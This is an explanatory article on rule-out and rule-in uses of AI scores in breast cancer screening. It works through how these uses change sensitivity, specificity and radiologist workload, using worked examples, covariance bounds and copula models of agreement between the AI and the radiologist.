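# Rule-in and rule-out use of AI scores in screening: effects on sensitivity, specificity and reader workload

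## How screening exams are read and where an AI score enters

Rule-out and rule-in are two ways of combining an artificial intelligence (AI) score with a radiologist's judgement in screening, which tests people without symptoms so that doctors can treat disease early. Under rule-out, an exam that the AI scores as low risk counts as negative and no radiologist reads it. Under rule-in, an exam that the AI scores as high risk either counts as positive, even if the radiologist saw nothing wrong, or goes back to a radiologist for review. Most of the evidence on both comes from breast cancer screening, where radiologists read mammograms (breast X-rays) from millions of women a year.

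### One reader or two

A standard screening exam consists of four images, two of each breast. In the United States, a single radiologist usually reads it, and *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the standard of care there. The radiologist compares the images with earlier ones, where the clinic has them, and assigns a category from a standard scale. That one person's decision determines whether the woman returns to routine screening or is recalled for further tests, such as extra views, ultrasound or a biopsy.

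Most European programmes use two readers. *Breast screening: guidance for image reading* (NHS Breast Screening Programme, 2024) makes double reading mandatory in England. Some readers are specially trained radiographers rather than radiologists. The second reader may see the first reader's opinion or work blind to it. If both readers find the exam normal, the woman gets a normal result, which the programme aims to give her within two weeks. If they disagree, the exam goes to arbitration, where a third reader or a small panel decides whether to recall her.

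Some services arbitrate exams that both readers flagged, as well as disagreements, to lower a high recall rate. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) compared five UK services in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. The three that arbitrated only disagreements sent 2.7% to 3.9% of exams to arbitration, while the two that arbitrated every proposed recall sent 5.6% and 12.1%.

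An arbitrator sees only exams that at least one reader has already flagged, so arbitration can overturn false alarms but cannot find a cancer that both readers missed. Any increase in cancers found must come from the second reader.

*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* measured that gain in 99,013 Dutch screens. The first radiologist recalled 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. The second, reading blind, added 612 recalls, and 82 of those women had cancer. The second reading therefore required 99,013 more readings, roughly 1,200 for each extra cancer, and produced 530 more false alarms. Similarly, *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* estimates that double reading with arbitration increases the number of cancers found by 6% to 15%.

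The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* suggest using two readers rather than one, based on moderate-certainty evidence. But many countries are short of radiologists who can do this work, which is a large part of the reason for interest in AI.

### What happens to 10,000 women

Fewer than 1 in 100 screened women has a cancer for the reader to find. The table scales down US results from 458,175 exams between 2011 and 2018, which Onega, Kerlikowske and Lee published in *National Performance Benchmarks for Screening Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (2023). Tomosynthesis is a form of mammography that images the breast in thin slices. A woman counts as having cancer if she received a diagnosis within 12 months of the exam and before her next one.

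| Per 10,000 exams | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 58 (true positives) | 776 (false positives) | 834 |
| Not recalled | 8 (false negatives) | 9,158 (true negatives) | 9,166 |
| Total | 66 | 9,934 | 10,000 |

All the usual measures of accuracy come from these cells.

- Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the screening process calls positive: 58 of 66, or 87.4% before rounding.
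- Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it calls negative: 9,158 of 9,934, or 92.2%. The remaining 7.8% is the false-positive fraction.
- The recall rate is the share of all screened women whom the clinic calls back: 834 of 10,000, or 8.3%.
- The cancer detection rate is the number of cancers found per 1,000 exams, here 5.8.
- Positive predictive value is the share of recalled women who have cancer: 58 of 834, about 7%.
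- Negative predictive value is the share of women with a negative result who do not have cancer: 9,158 of 9,166, or 99.9%.

Nearly all of a radiologist's reading time goes to women without cancer, because there are about 150 exams without a cancer for every exam with one. Christiane Kuhl, who directs radiology at Aachen University Hospital, told the trade publication AuntMinnieEurope that reading hundreds of mammograms without finding a cancer is "an inhuman task".

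Because of the same imbalance, small changes in specificity affect many women. If specificity falls by one percentage point, 99 more women in every 10,000 screened get a false alarm, which is more than the number who have cancer. According to *Identifying normal mammograms in a large screening population using artificial intelligence*, a false alarm can leave a woman anxious about breast cancer for up to three years and makes her less likely to return for screening.

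Negative predictive value hardly changes. A clinic that recalled nobody would still reach 99.3% in this population, because 9,934 of the 10,000 women have no cancer. A negative predictive value above 99% is therefore weak evidence for a rule-out system unless the study also reports the number of cancers among the exams removed.

Screening results vary widely between countries. *Detection and interval cancer rates during the transition from screen-film to digital* reports that the Dutch national programme recalled only 178 women per 10,000 screens between 2004 and 2011 and found 57 cancers among them. That is almost as many cancers per screen as in the US, from about a fifth of the recalls, with a specificity of 98.8%. The two populations differ in age and in how often women attend, so the gap does not measure the skill of the readers. But it does mean that there are many more false alarms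 for an AI score to remove in an American clinic than in a Dutch one.

Individual radiologists vary too. In the latest US figures, covering 2011 to 2021, BCSC's *Performance Measures* put 71.5% of radiologists inside the range of recall rates that experts consider acceptable for tomosynthesis, which runs from 5% to 12%. (BCSC is the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a network of US mammography registries.)

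### Cancers that nobody flags

The eight false negatives in the table cannot be identified on the day of the exam. A woman with a negative result has no further tests, so a missed cancer goes undetected until she notices a symptom or attends her next screen. A cancer diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next one is due is called an interval cancer.

In England, about 9 in every 1,000 screened women have a cancer found at screening and about 3 more have an interval cancer, according to the NHS programme's guidance *Breast screening: reporting, classification and monitoring of interval cancers* (2024). Most interval cancers are not reading errors. When reviewers go back to the earlier mammogram, they find no visible cancer in about 80% of cases, and in another 13% the signs are so subtle that most readers would have passed them. Most readers would have caught the remaining 7%, which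 is about 2 in every 10,000 women screened.

An AI system might pick up some of the subtle cancers. When Kelly and colleagues ran Google's mammography system on old exams from 115,973 UK women, it flagged 25.0% of the exams that preceded an interval cancer. It marked the precise lesion in only 58.1% of those flagged exams, so it located about one interval cancer in seven. In the other flagged exams, a radiologist following the mark might well have looked in the wrong place.

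Measured sensitivity depends on the length of follow-up because missed cancers surface late. US benchmarks use 12 months of follow-up and Dutch figures use two years. The English programme, which screens every three years, counts interval cancers over 36 months. Kelly and colleagues used 39 months and also counted cancers found at the next screening round. Of the 2,001 cancers in their data, 876 were found at the original screen, 336 between screens and 789 at the next round. The AI's sensitivity was 54.1% for all 2,001 cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. At the same setting, the AI's sensitivity was 91.3% for the 876 cancers found at the original screen.

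Both figures are valid, but the higher one leaves out every cancer that the human readers missed, and the lower one includes some that were probably not yet visible at screening. Two equally good systems may therefore have reported sensitivities of 90% in one study and 55% in another.

Programmes can measure recall and detection rates without this wait, which helps to explain why they rely on them. *Test performance metrics for breast, cervical, colon, and lung cancer screening*, a review of screening guidelines, found that all 11 breast guidelines used the recall rate, 10 used the detection rate and only 7 used the interval cancer rate. The interval cancer rate is particularly important for rule-out, because a cancer in an exam that nobody reads will not show up in any figure until the woman falls ill or attends again.

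### From a score to an action

An AI system for mammography gives each exam a score, with higher scores for more suspicious exams. The score is not necessarily a probability of cancer. Kelly and colleagues noted that their system's scores were not perfectly calibrated as probabilities. To act on the scores, a programme has to choose a threshold above or below which it handles exams differently.

Lowering the threshold for suspicion catches more cancers but also flags more healthy women. Plotting sensitivity against the false-positive fraction at every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve (AUC) is a common summary of how well the scores separate women with cancer from women without it. A screening programme operates at one point on the curve, set by the threshold it chooses.

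Rule-out and rule-in need very different thresholds. In a modelled example, Mastrianni and colleagues set the rule-out threshold so that 55% of people without disease scored above it, and the rule-in threshold so that 5% did. Among the 9,934 healthy women in the table, these thresholds would remove about 4,470 exams from the reading list and flag about 497 women as high risk. Since almost everyone screened is healthy, the share of all exams that rule-out removes is close to the AI's specificity at that threshold.

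A threshold that works in one place may not work in another. Kelly and colleagues also ran their system live at two London services, without letting it affect any woman's result. They had set the thresholds on data from around 2016, and the live test began in late 2023. In the first weeks, the AI would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. They then raised the thresholds, which lowered the AI's recall rates to 6.7% and 10%.

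Newer mammography machines were a likely cause. In the older data, the system recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer model and 6.3% of those imaged on its predecessor from the same manufacturer. The researchers could use only recall rates to reset the thresholds because cancer outcomes were not yet known. Monitoring recall rates is a good way to detect upward drift in scores, because extra recalls are easy to see. If scores drifted downwards, a rule-out threshold would remove more exams, possibly including some with cancer, and the change would be harder to notice.

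### The jobs a score can do

Clinics and researchers have put AI scores to at least five uses, and only two of them are rule-out and rule-in.

The mildest use of an AI score is to sort the reading order so that radiologists see the most suspicious exams first. Every exam still gets its usual reading, but the suspicious ones can be read sooner. In the London test, the AI finished a median of 18 minutes after the exam, while the first human reading came about two days after the exam.

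A score can also come with marks on the image that point the radiologist to suspicious areas. The radiologist still makes the decision. The European Society of Breast Imaging recommends this for all current AI tools, and its guidance (Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues, 2025, in *ESR Essentials*) lets the radiologist overrule the AI without giving a reason.

In a double-reading programme, AI can replace one of the two human readers, with disagreements still going to arbitration. When Kelly and colleagues simulated this on their UK data, human readings before arbitration fell by 46.4%, but arbitration readings rose by 60.3% because the AI and the human disagreed more often than two humans had. Total reading effort fell by 32.1%. This figure counts each arbitration as five ordinary readings, so the saving depends on that assumption.

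The other two uses change who gets a reading or a recall. Under rule-out, a woman with a low score gets a negative result without any radiologist seeing her images. Under rule-in, the score adds patients to those recalled by the ordinary reading. Regulators and guideline writers have been slower to accept these uses. Mastrianni and colleagues report that the AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) mainly assist the reader or prioritise exams. The European Commission's guidelines suggest AI support for double reading, on evidence of very low certainty, and advise against replacing double reading with a single reader supported by AI.

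Authors use the word "triage" for several of these jobs, which causes confusion. In US regulation it means only sorting the queue. The federal rule on triage software, which FindLaw reproduces, states: "The device does not remove cases from a reading queue." Schiaffino and colleagues use the word for a Swedish trial in which one radiologist read each low-scoring exam and two read each high-scoring exam, so a person still read every exam. Elsewhere it covers AI working alone. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* describes a standalone reader "for triage or replacement of radiologists". The quickest way to tell what a paper means is to check how many radiologists read a low-scoring exam; if none do, the paper is about rule-out.

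## The two combination rules and their arithmetic

We can work out what the two rules do by treating the AI and the radiologist as two tests that each give a yes or a no. The AI is positive when an exam's score is above the threshold, and the radiologist is positive when he or she would recall the woman.

Rule-out recalls a woman only if both results are positive. Statisticians call this rule believe-the-negative because a single negative returns her to routine screening. Rule-in recalls her if either result is positive, so it is called believe-the-positive. Other authors call the two rules AND and OR, or "Both+" and "Any+". Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) complain in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* that the field has no common vocabulary.

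The calculations below use an invented example with figures close to US screening results. Of 10,000 women, 80 have cancer. The radiologist has 85% sensitivity and 92% specificity, so she finds 68 of the 80 cancers and recalls 794 of the 9,920 women without cancer. The rule-out AI has a low threshold, with 95% sensitivity and 60% specificity. The rule-in AI has a high threshold, with 60% sensitivity and 97% specificity. The two could be the same software at different settings. In a programme with double reading, "the radiologist" means the final decision of both readers and the arbitrator.

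### Accuracy if the two are independent

The first calculation assumes that the AI and the radiologist are independent given disease status. Among women with cancer, the AI is as likely to flag a cancer that the radiologist misses as one that the radiologist finds. Among women without cancer, the AI is as likely to raise a false alarm whether or not the radiologist does. The chance of any pair of results is therefore the product of the separate chances. The radiologist recalls 85% of the 80 cancers and the rule-out AI flags 95% of those, so both flag 0.95 × 0.85 × 80 = 64.6 cancers. The table gives the counts for every combination. Fractional counts are averages over many groups of 10,000.

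| Who is positive | Rule-out AI: cancer | Rule-out AI: no cancer | Rule-in AI: cancer | Rule-in AI: no cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 64.6 | 317 | 40.8 | 24 |
| Radiologist only | 3.4 | 476 | 27.2 | 770 |
| AI only | 11.4 | 3,651 | 7.2 | 274 |
| Neither | 0.6 | 5,476 | 4.8 | 8,853 |

Rule-out recalls only the women in the "both" row. Rule-in recalls everyone except those in the "neither" row. The formulas follow:

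- Rule-out sensitivity = AI sensitivity × radiologist sensitivity = 0.95 × 0.85 = 80.8%.
- Rule-out specificity = AI specificity + (1 − AI specificity) × radiologist specificity = 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.92 = 96.8%.
- Rule-in sensitivity = AI sensitivity + (1 − AI sensitivity) × radiologist sensitivity = 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.85 = 94%.
- Rule-in specificity = AI specificity × radiologist specificity = 0.97 × 0.92 = 89.2%.

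The formula for rule-out specificity has two parts because a woman without cancer can get a negative result from the AI or, if the AI retains her exam, from the radiologist. The formula for rule-in sensitivity also has two parts because a woman with cancer can get a positive result from the AI or, if the AI does not flag her exam, from the radiologist. Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference, gives these formulas for any two tests.

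Compared with the radiologist alone, rule-out misses about 3 more cancers and avoids about 476 false positives. Rule-in finds about 7 more cancers and adds about 274 false positives.

The same formulas can give a much worse tradeoff when the AI is weaker. Obuchowski and Bullen (2019), in *Statistical considerations for testing an AI algorithm used for prescreening*, planned a study of a rule-out AI for lung cancer CT scans. Human readers had a sensitivity of 93.8% and a specificity of 73.4%, and the developers expected the AI to have a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 30%. The formulas give a combined sensitivity of 88%, a loss of nearly six points, and a combined specificity of 81%.

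The threshold has to suit the rule. Mastrianni and colleagues point out that, for any one AI threshold, the sensitivities of the two rules add up to the AI's sensitivity plus the radiologist's, and the same is true of their false-positive fractions. Using the low threshold for rule-in would find 79 of the 80 cancers but recall 4,444 women without cancer, while using the high threshold for rule-out would find only 41 cancers.

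### What neither rule can do

Rule-out can change a result only from recall to negative, which happens when the radiologist would have recalled a woman but her AI score is low. The women recalled under rule-out are therefore a subset of those the radiologist would have recalled, so rule-out cannot detect more cancers than the radiologist alone. Even a perfect AI would leave sensitivity at 85%, although it would raise specificity to 100%.

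Rule-in can only add recalls, so it keeps every false alarm the radiologist raises, and its specificity cannot exceed the radiologist's 92%. A perfect AI would find all 80 cancers under this rule, but the programme would still recall the same 794 women without cancer.

These ceilings do not require independence, but they do require the radiologist to make the same decision about each exam as before, which Fan, Thompson and colleagues (2023) call consistent behaviour in *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices*. Researchers usually simulate rule-out by running an AI over old exams and cancelling the recalls for those it scores low, which builds in this assumption. In such a study, sensitivity can only fall or stay the same and specificity can only rise or stay the same, so a gain in specificity is not by itself evidence that the AI is any good.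 In real use, the retained exams contain a higher proportion of cancers (1.9% in the example, against 0.8% of all exams), and a radiologist who knew that might recall more readily. Sensitivity could then exceed the ceiling.

The losses have limits too. Rule-out can lose only cancers that the AI misses, which is 5% of 80, or 4. Rule-in can add only the AI's own false positives, which is 3% of 9,920, or 298. Margaret Pepe's textbook on diagnostic tests states these limits in general form, as Broemeling (2011), in *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias*, reports:

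- Rule-out sensitivity is at least the sum of the two sensitivities minus one. Here that is 0.95 + 0.85 − 1 = 80%.
- The rule-in false-positive fraction is at most the sum of the two false-positive fractions. Here that is 0.03 + 0.08 = 11%, which means a specificity of at least 89%.

A programme can therefore cap the harm in advance by choosing the AI's threshold, without knowing how the AI's errors overlap with the radiologist's. This works only if the AI performs at that threshold as it did in testing. The gains have no guaranteed minimum. The rule-out AI could avoid anywhere from none to all of the 794 false positives, and the rule-in AI could find anywhere from none to all of the 12 cancers that the radiologist misses.

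### Adding a covariance term

Assuming that two tests are independent simplifies the arithmetic, but the assumption is usually false. Hudak, Welton and colleagues (2026), in *A joint meta-analysis framework for the accuracy of two diagnostic tests*, give two common reasons: the tests rely on the same biological signal, or the disease varies in severity and severe cases are easier for every test to detect. Both apply when an AI and a radiologist read the same mammogram, because a large tumour is easier for both to see than a faint one in dense tissue.

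The correction needs one number for each group of women. Call the covariance among women with cancer c₁. It is the amount by which the share of cancers that both flag exceeds the product of the two sensitivities. Agreement has to come from somewhere, so c₁ is added to the "both" and "neither" shares and subtracted from "radiologist only" and "AI only". The covariance among women without cancer, c₀, works the same way. The four formulas become:

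- Rule-out sensitivity = independent value + c₁.
- Rule-out specificity = independent value − c₀.
- Rule-in sensitivity = independent value − c₁.
- Rule-in specificity = independent value + c₀.

If c₁ were 0.02 for the rule-out AI, 82.8% of the cancers would be flagged by both the reader and the AI instead of 80.8%, and the programme would lose 1.8 cancers instead of 3.4.

The covariance cannot take just any value. Both cannot flag more cancers than the less sensitive of the two flags alone, so c₁ is at most the smaller sensitivity minus the product of the two. For the rule-out AI, this allows c₁ to run from −0.0075 to 0.0425. Working through the same limits for each formula gives the full range of possible results:

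| | If independent | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-out sensitivity | 80.8% | 80% | 85% |
| Rule-out specificity | 96.8% | 92% | 100% |
| Rule-in sensitivity | 94% | 85% | 100% |
| Rule-in specificity | 89.2% | 89% | 92% |

Rule-out lowers sensitivity and rule-in lowers specificity. Assuming that the AI and the radiologist are independent puts both values close to the bottom of their ranges. The AI and the radiologist normally agree more often than chance, so a calculation that assumes independence will slightly overstate these losses. It may overstate the gains in rule-out specificity and rule-in sensitivity by much more, because their ranges are wide.

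Some papers report a correlation instead of a covariance. Fanshawe and colleagues use the phi coefficient, which is the covariance divided by the square root of Se₁(1 − Se₁)Se₂(1 − Se₂), where Se₁ and Se₂ are the two sensitivities. The phi coefficient can reach 1 only when the sensitivities are equal. For the rule-out AI and the radiologist in the example, its maximum is 0.55, so a correlation of 0.5 would mean close to complete overlap.

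Fanshawe and colleagues show how far the independence assumption can mislead, using a stool test for bowel cancer that patients with symptoms took twice. One test found 9 of 10 cancers. If the two tests had been independent, calling a patient positive when either was positive would have raised sensitivity from 90% to 99%. But the second test missed the same cancer as the first, so sensitivity stayed at 90%. Specificity fell from 90% to 86%, rather than to 81% as independence implied. Ten cancers are far too few to measure sensitivity, and two runs of one test probably overlap more than an AI and a person do, but both errors are in the direction expected from the formulas. Mastrianni and colleagues also found that, on mammography data, predictions assuming independence fitted worse than those using the measured correlations.

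### How many exams radiologists read

Under rule-out, the saving depends only on the AI and on how common the disease is. Mastrianni and colleagues give the formula:

Share ruled out = (1 − prevalence) × AI specificity + prevalence × (1 − AI sensitivity)

In the example, the AI removes 0.992 × 0.60 + 0.008 × 0.05 = 59.6% of exams. Of 10,000 exams, it removes 5,956, including 4 with cancer, and leaves 4,044 to read. Because prevalence is so low, the second term is very small, so the AI's specificity approximates the share removed.

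The shortcut fails for test sets in which researchers have deliberately included many cancers. Obuchowski and Bullen note that up to half the subjects in reader studies of detection software often have the disease. In such a set, the same AI would remove only 32.5% of the exams. A workload figure from such a study needs to be recalculated at the real prevalence before anyone uses it to plan staffing.

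The formula is for the case where the AI goes first. The order doesn't affect accuracy, because the women flagged by both are the same whichever result arrives first. Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou (2024), in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, compare parallel testing, where everyone gets both tests, with series testing, where the first result can make the second test unnecessary. They find that sensitivity and specificity are identical, but series testing needs fewer tests.

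With the AI first, rule-out needs 10,000 AI runs and 4,044 readings. With the radiologist first, it needs 10,000 readings and 862 AI runs, because the AI checks only the exams that the radiologist wants to recall. The radiologist-first order uses fewer tests in total, 10,862 against 14,044. Comparing totals would make sense for two swabs of similar price, and Böttcher and colleagues developed their model mainly with COVID-19 tests in mind. In screening, readings are scarcer than AI runs, and only the AI-first order reduces the number of readings.

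In the radiologist-first order, the AI can veto recalls. If the radiologist's decisions do not change, this order loses the same 3 cancers and avoids the same 476 false positives, and a person still sees every exam. It could therefore suit a programme whose main problem is false alarms, but it would not help one that is short of radiologists.

Rule-in saves little reading at best. The AI flags 346 exams, 48 of them with cancer. If a programme runs the AI first and recalls these women without anyone reading their exams, 9,654 exams are left to read, a saving of 3.5%.

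A second look adds work because the radiologist reads all 10,000 exams and then rereads the 281 that the AI flagged but the radiologist did not recall at first, for a total of 10,281 reads. The radiologist can reject the AI's flags, so sensitivity and specificity fall between those of the radiologist alone and those of full rule-in. In the example, sensitivity would be between 85% and 94% and specificity between 89.2% and 92%. If the radiologist accepted two thirds of the 7 flagged cancers and a quarter of the 274 false alarms, the programme would detect about 5 more cancers and have about 68 more false positives.

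In lung screening, the two rules also affected workload differently. The review *Updates in Lung Cancer Screening* describes simulations in which radiologists read only the CT scans that an AI marked positive. Mean interpretation time per scan fell from 164 to 143 seconds, and the recall rate fell from 22.1% to 20.8%. When radiologists instead used the AI as a backup, re-reading exams where it indicated a missed finding, neither interpretation time nor the recall rate fell.

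### Predictive values and likelihood ratios

Each rule improves either sensitivity or specificity at the expense of the other, so statisticians looked for measures that account for both. The table lists the main candidates for the example, assuming independence.

| | Radiologist alone | Rule-out | Rule-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 68 | 64.6 | 75.2 |
| False positives | 794 | 317 | 1,067 |
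| Positive predictive value | 7.9% | 16.9% | 6.6% |
| Negative predictive value | 99.87% | 99.84% | 99.95% |
| Positive likelihood ratio | 10.6 | 25.2 | 8.7 |
| Negative likelihood ratio | 0.163 | 0.199 | 0.067 |

According to Fanshawe and colleagues' summary of Marshall's *The Predictive Value of Simple Rules for Combining Two Diagnostic Tests* (1989), believe-the-negative raises the positive predictive value and lowers the negative one in most realistic cases, and believe-the-positive does the reverse.

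Rule-out turns 480 recalls into negatives, and 0.7% of those women have cancer. That is well below the 7.9% among all the women the radiologist recalls, so removing them raises the cancer rate among the remaining recalls. But it is above the 0.13% among women the radiologist already calls negative, so adding them slightly raises the cancer rate among the negatives.

Exceptions to Marshall's pattern can arise when the two tests are highly correlated and the correlation differs between people with and without the disease. In the example, rule-out would raise the negative predictive value if it lost fewer than one cancer for every 760 false positives it avoided. That could happen only if the radiologist would also have missed nearly all the cancers that the AI missed.

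Likelihood ratios give the same information without depending on prevalence. The positive likelihood ratio is sensitivity divided by the false-positive fraction, or how many times as often a woman with cancer gets a positive result as a woman without. The negative likelihood ratio is one minus sensitivity, divided by specificity, and lower is better. Macaskill, Walter and colleagues (2002), in *Assessing the gain in diagnostic performance when combining two diagnostic tests*, used both ratios to compare a combination of tests with one of its components, taking cervical screening by Pap smear and HPV test as their example. If the combination is better on both ratios, it is the better test. If it is better on one and worse on the other, as with both rules in the example, they compare the expected numbers of extra true positives and extra false positives.

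The rate at which AI and radiologist agree is a simpler measure, but it is misleading for rule-out. The rule-out AI agrees with 44% of the radiologist's 862 recalls. A perfect AI would agree with only 8%, because it would confirm the 68 cancers and reject every false alarm. Obuchowski and Bullen dropped agreement studies from their plans because an AI with better specificity gets a worse agreement rate.

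### When a rule beats the radiologist alone

If neither option is better on both ratios, the choice depends on how many false positives a programme would accept to find one more cancer. In the example, rule-out avoids 140 false positives for each cancer it loses, and rule-in adds 38 for each extra cancer it finds. Rule-out is therefore better on accuracy than not using it if the programme would accept fewer than 140, and rule-in is better than not using it if the programme would accept more than 38.

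Fan and colleagues, most of whom work at the FDA, take that number to be 162 for American screening, give or take 14%. The estimate comes from earlier research, which assumed that experienced radiologists already recall women at the point that best balances the two kinds of error. At 162, rule-in is clearly worthwhile. Rule-out falls a little short, although its break-even value of 140 is just inside the margin of error. The assumption may not hold, since radiologists may also recall women for fear of being sued. The estimate also doesn't count the benefit of the 5,956 readings that rule-out saves, which are the main reason to consider it.

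Another common measure, the Youden index, is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. It is 0.770 for the radiologist, 0.776 for rule-out and 0.832 for rule-in, so rule-out is slightly better than the radiologist on this measure. The index gives a point of sensitivity the same weight as a point of specificity. With 80 cancers among 10,000 women, detecting one more cancer therefore counts as much as avoiding 124 false alarms. This ratio depends only on prevalence and would be 9 if one woman in ten had cancer.

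McClish, Wilk and Schubert (2019), in *Choosing between the BP and BN sequential strategies*, used the Youden index to compare both rules with a single test over a wide range of assumptions. In about 75% of cases, one of the two rules was more accurate than a single test, with believe-the-positive and believe-the-negative each ahead about half the time. When accuracy did not separate the options, they compared costs, and low prevalence favoured believe-the-negative. That fits the arithmetic, since when disease is rare, most people test negative on the first test and, under that rule, need no second one. However, they compared the strategies at their optimal points, and a radiologist's threshold can't be set the way a machine's can. Adding AI to an existing reading service is therefore likely to beat a single test less often.

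Local practice matters as much as the AI. The figure of 140 for rule-out is the product of two numbers:

- The AI's specificity divided by the share of cancers it misses, 0.60 ÷ 0.05 = 12.
- The radiologist's false positives per cancer found, 794 ÷ 68 = 11.7.

The Dutch programme had a much lower recall rate, with only about 2 false positives per cancer found. The same rule-out AI would avoid about 25 false positives there for each cancer it lost. Fan and colleagues did not apply the American figure of 162 to European data because training and practice differ, so it can't be used to judge whether 25 would be acceptable. The case for rule-out in the Netherlands would have to rest mainly on saving reading time.

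Researchers can estimate the trade-off between sensitivity and specificity much more easily for rule-out than for rule-in. A simulated rule-out changes the result only for women whom the radiologist recalled, and those women had further tests. Researchers can use old screening records to count how many of the detected cancers the AI would have missed and how many false alarms it would have prevented. Rule-in changes the result for women whom nobody recalled, and finding out which of them had cancer takes years of follow-up.

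Broemeling uses hypothetical CT and MRI results for lung cancer, in which patients who were negative on both tests had no biopsy. The total number of cancers is therefore unknown, so neither rule's sensitivity can be calculated, but the ratio of their sensitivities can. Believe-the-positive found 2.5 times as many cancers as believe-the-negative, with 6.5 times as many false positives.

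## How agreement between AI and radiologist changes each rule

The covariances c₁ and c₀ describe how far the AI and the radiologist agree at one pair of thresholds. A programme can fix the AI's threshold but not a radiologist's, which may change from year to year. A fair comparison of the two rules therefore has to cover every threshold a radiologist might use, which requires the ROC curve, the plot of sensitivity against the false-positive fraction.

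### The joint ROC curve

A radiologist has an ROC curve just as an AI system does, with a point for each level of readiness to recall. Screening records usually contain only the point her actual recalls produced. To estimate the rest, researchers must ask her to rate how suspicious each exam looks, or assume a shape for the curve.

Mastrianni and colleagues draw a joint ROC curve for the AI and the radiologist by fixing the AI's threshold and varying the radiologist's. Under rule-out, the curve starts at the bottom left corner, where the radiologist recalls nobody and the programme has no cancers found and no false alarms. If she recalled every woman whose exam she read, the programme would recall exactly the women the AI had flagged, so the curve ends at the AI's own false-positive fraction and sensitivity. In the previous section's example, the rule-out AI has 95% sensitivity and 60% specificity,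 so the curve ends at a false-positive fraction of 40% and a sensitivity of 95%.

The rule-in curve begins at the AI's operating point. If the radiologist recalls nobody, the programme still recalls the women the AI flags. In the example, these are 60% of the women with cancer and 3% of those without. As she recalls more women, the curve climbs to the top right corner, where everyone is recalled. Thompson (2003), in *Assessing the diagnostic accuracy of a sequence of tests*, derived the same starting point for any two tests in sequence, such as repeated blood tests for prostate cancer.

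Neither joint curve covers the full range, so Mastrianni and colleagues measure a partial area, the area under the part of the curve that exists. Obuchowski and Bullen had proposed using the full area to test rule-out devices, because a radiologist who changes her threshold moves along her curve without changing the area under it. In their lung cancer example, they drew a complete curve through the combined result of 88% sensitivity and 81% specificity. Its area was 0.929, compared with 0.937 for the readers alone. But the AI in that example had a false-positive fraction of 70%, so the real joint curve would have stopped at 70%, and some of the 0.929 comes from the part beyond it, which no radiologist could reach.

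They also calculated that, to leave the area unchanged, an AI with a specificity of 50% needs a sensitivity of at least 91%, and one with a specificity of 10% needs at least 99%. For both figures, they assumed that the AI and the readers are independent.

If both thresholds can move, many pairs of thresholds can give the same combined false-positive fraction but different sensitivities. In Thompson's invented example, a person takes a test twice and counts as positive if either result is positive. At an overall false-positive fraction of 10%, sensitivity was 30% with one pair of thresholds, 35% with equal thresholds and 39% with the best pair. Many statisticians compare rules using only the best pair at each false-positive fraction. This suits two laboratory tests, but Mastrianni and colleagues avoid it because a clinic can't tune a commercial AI product and a radiologist in this way.

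### Copulas

Drawing a joint curve requires knowing how often the AI and the radiologist give high scores to the same exams. Their scales may differ; one might run from 0 to 100 while the other has a handful of categories. A copula avoids this problem by using ranks. Each woman with cancer is assigned two percentiles within that group, one for her score from the AI and one for her score from the radiologist. The copula C(u, v) is the share of these women who fall below percentile u on the AI's ranking and below percentile v on the radiologist's.

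The copula describes agreement only, because ranks within a group carry no information about how well either reader separates women with cancer from women without it. Sklar's theorem guarantees that any pair of scores can be split up in this way:

G(x, y) = C(F_A(x), F_B(y))

Here G(x, y) is the share of the group with an AI score of at most x and a radiologist's score of at most y, while F_A and F_B are the shares for each score alone. A researcher can therefore fit each reader's accuracy separately and then model their agreement, using one copula for women with cancer and another for women without.

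If u is the share of a group that the AI calls negative and v is the share that the radiologist would not recall, then both rules follow from C:

- Share positive under rule-out = 1 − u − v + C(u, v).
- Share positive under rule-in = 1 − C(u, v).

Applied to women with cancer, these shares are sensitivities. Applied to women without, they are false-positive fractions.

In the example, the rule-out AI misses 5% of cancers and the radiologist misses 15%. If their misses are independent, C is u × v, so both miss 0.75% of cancers and the combined sensitivity is 80.75%, as before. If they rank the cancers identically, C is the smaller of u and v. The radiologist then misses every cancer that the AI misses, so rule-out does not reduce sensitivity.

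Real readers fall in between, and the Gaussian copula is the best known way of filling the gap:

C(u, v) = Φ₂(Φ⁻¹(u), Φ⁻¹(v); ρ)

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a percentile into a position on a standard bell curve. Φ₂ is the chance that two bell-curve variables with correlation ρ both fall below their respective positions. When ρ is 0.5, the share of cancers that both the AI and the radiologist miss is 2.5%, and the combined sensitivity is 82.5%.

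Mastrianni and colleagues also use the Gumbel, Clayton and Frank copulas, which belong to another family. Two copulas with the same overall correlation can distribute agreement differently across the scores. Under the Gaussian copula, agreement weakens among extreme scores. Under the Clayton copula, (u^−θ + v^−θ − 1)^(−1/θ), it is strongest among the lowest scores, as would happen if the faintest cancers were invisible to everyone. A Clayton copula with θ = 1 has the same rank correlation as the Gaussian with ρ = 0.5, but under it 3.9% of cancers are missed by both readers. Rule-out would lose 0.9 of the 80 cancers in the example, compared with 2.0 under the Gaussian.

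### The two theorems

In both formulas, u and v depend on how accurate each reader is, and only C depends on how much they agree. Stronger agreement makes C larger. Mastrianni and colleagues use this to prove two theorems:

- The partial area under the rule-out curve grows as the correlation among diseased people rises, and shrinks as the correlation among non-diseased people rises.
- The partial area under the rule-in curve does the opposite. It grows as the correlation among diseased people falls, and as the correlation among non-diseased people rises.

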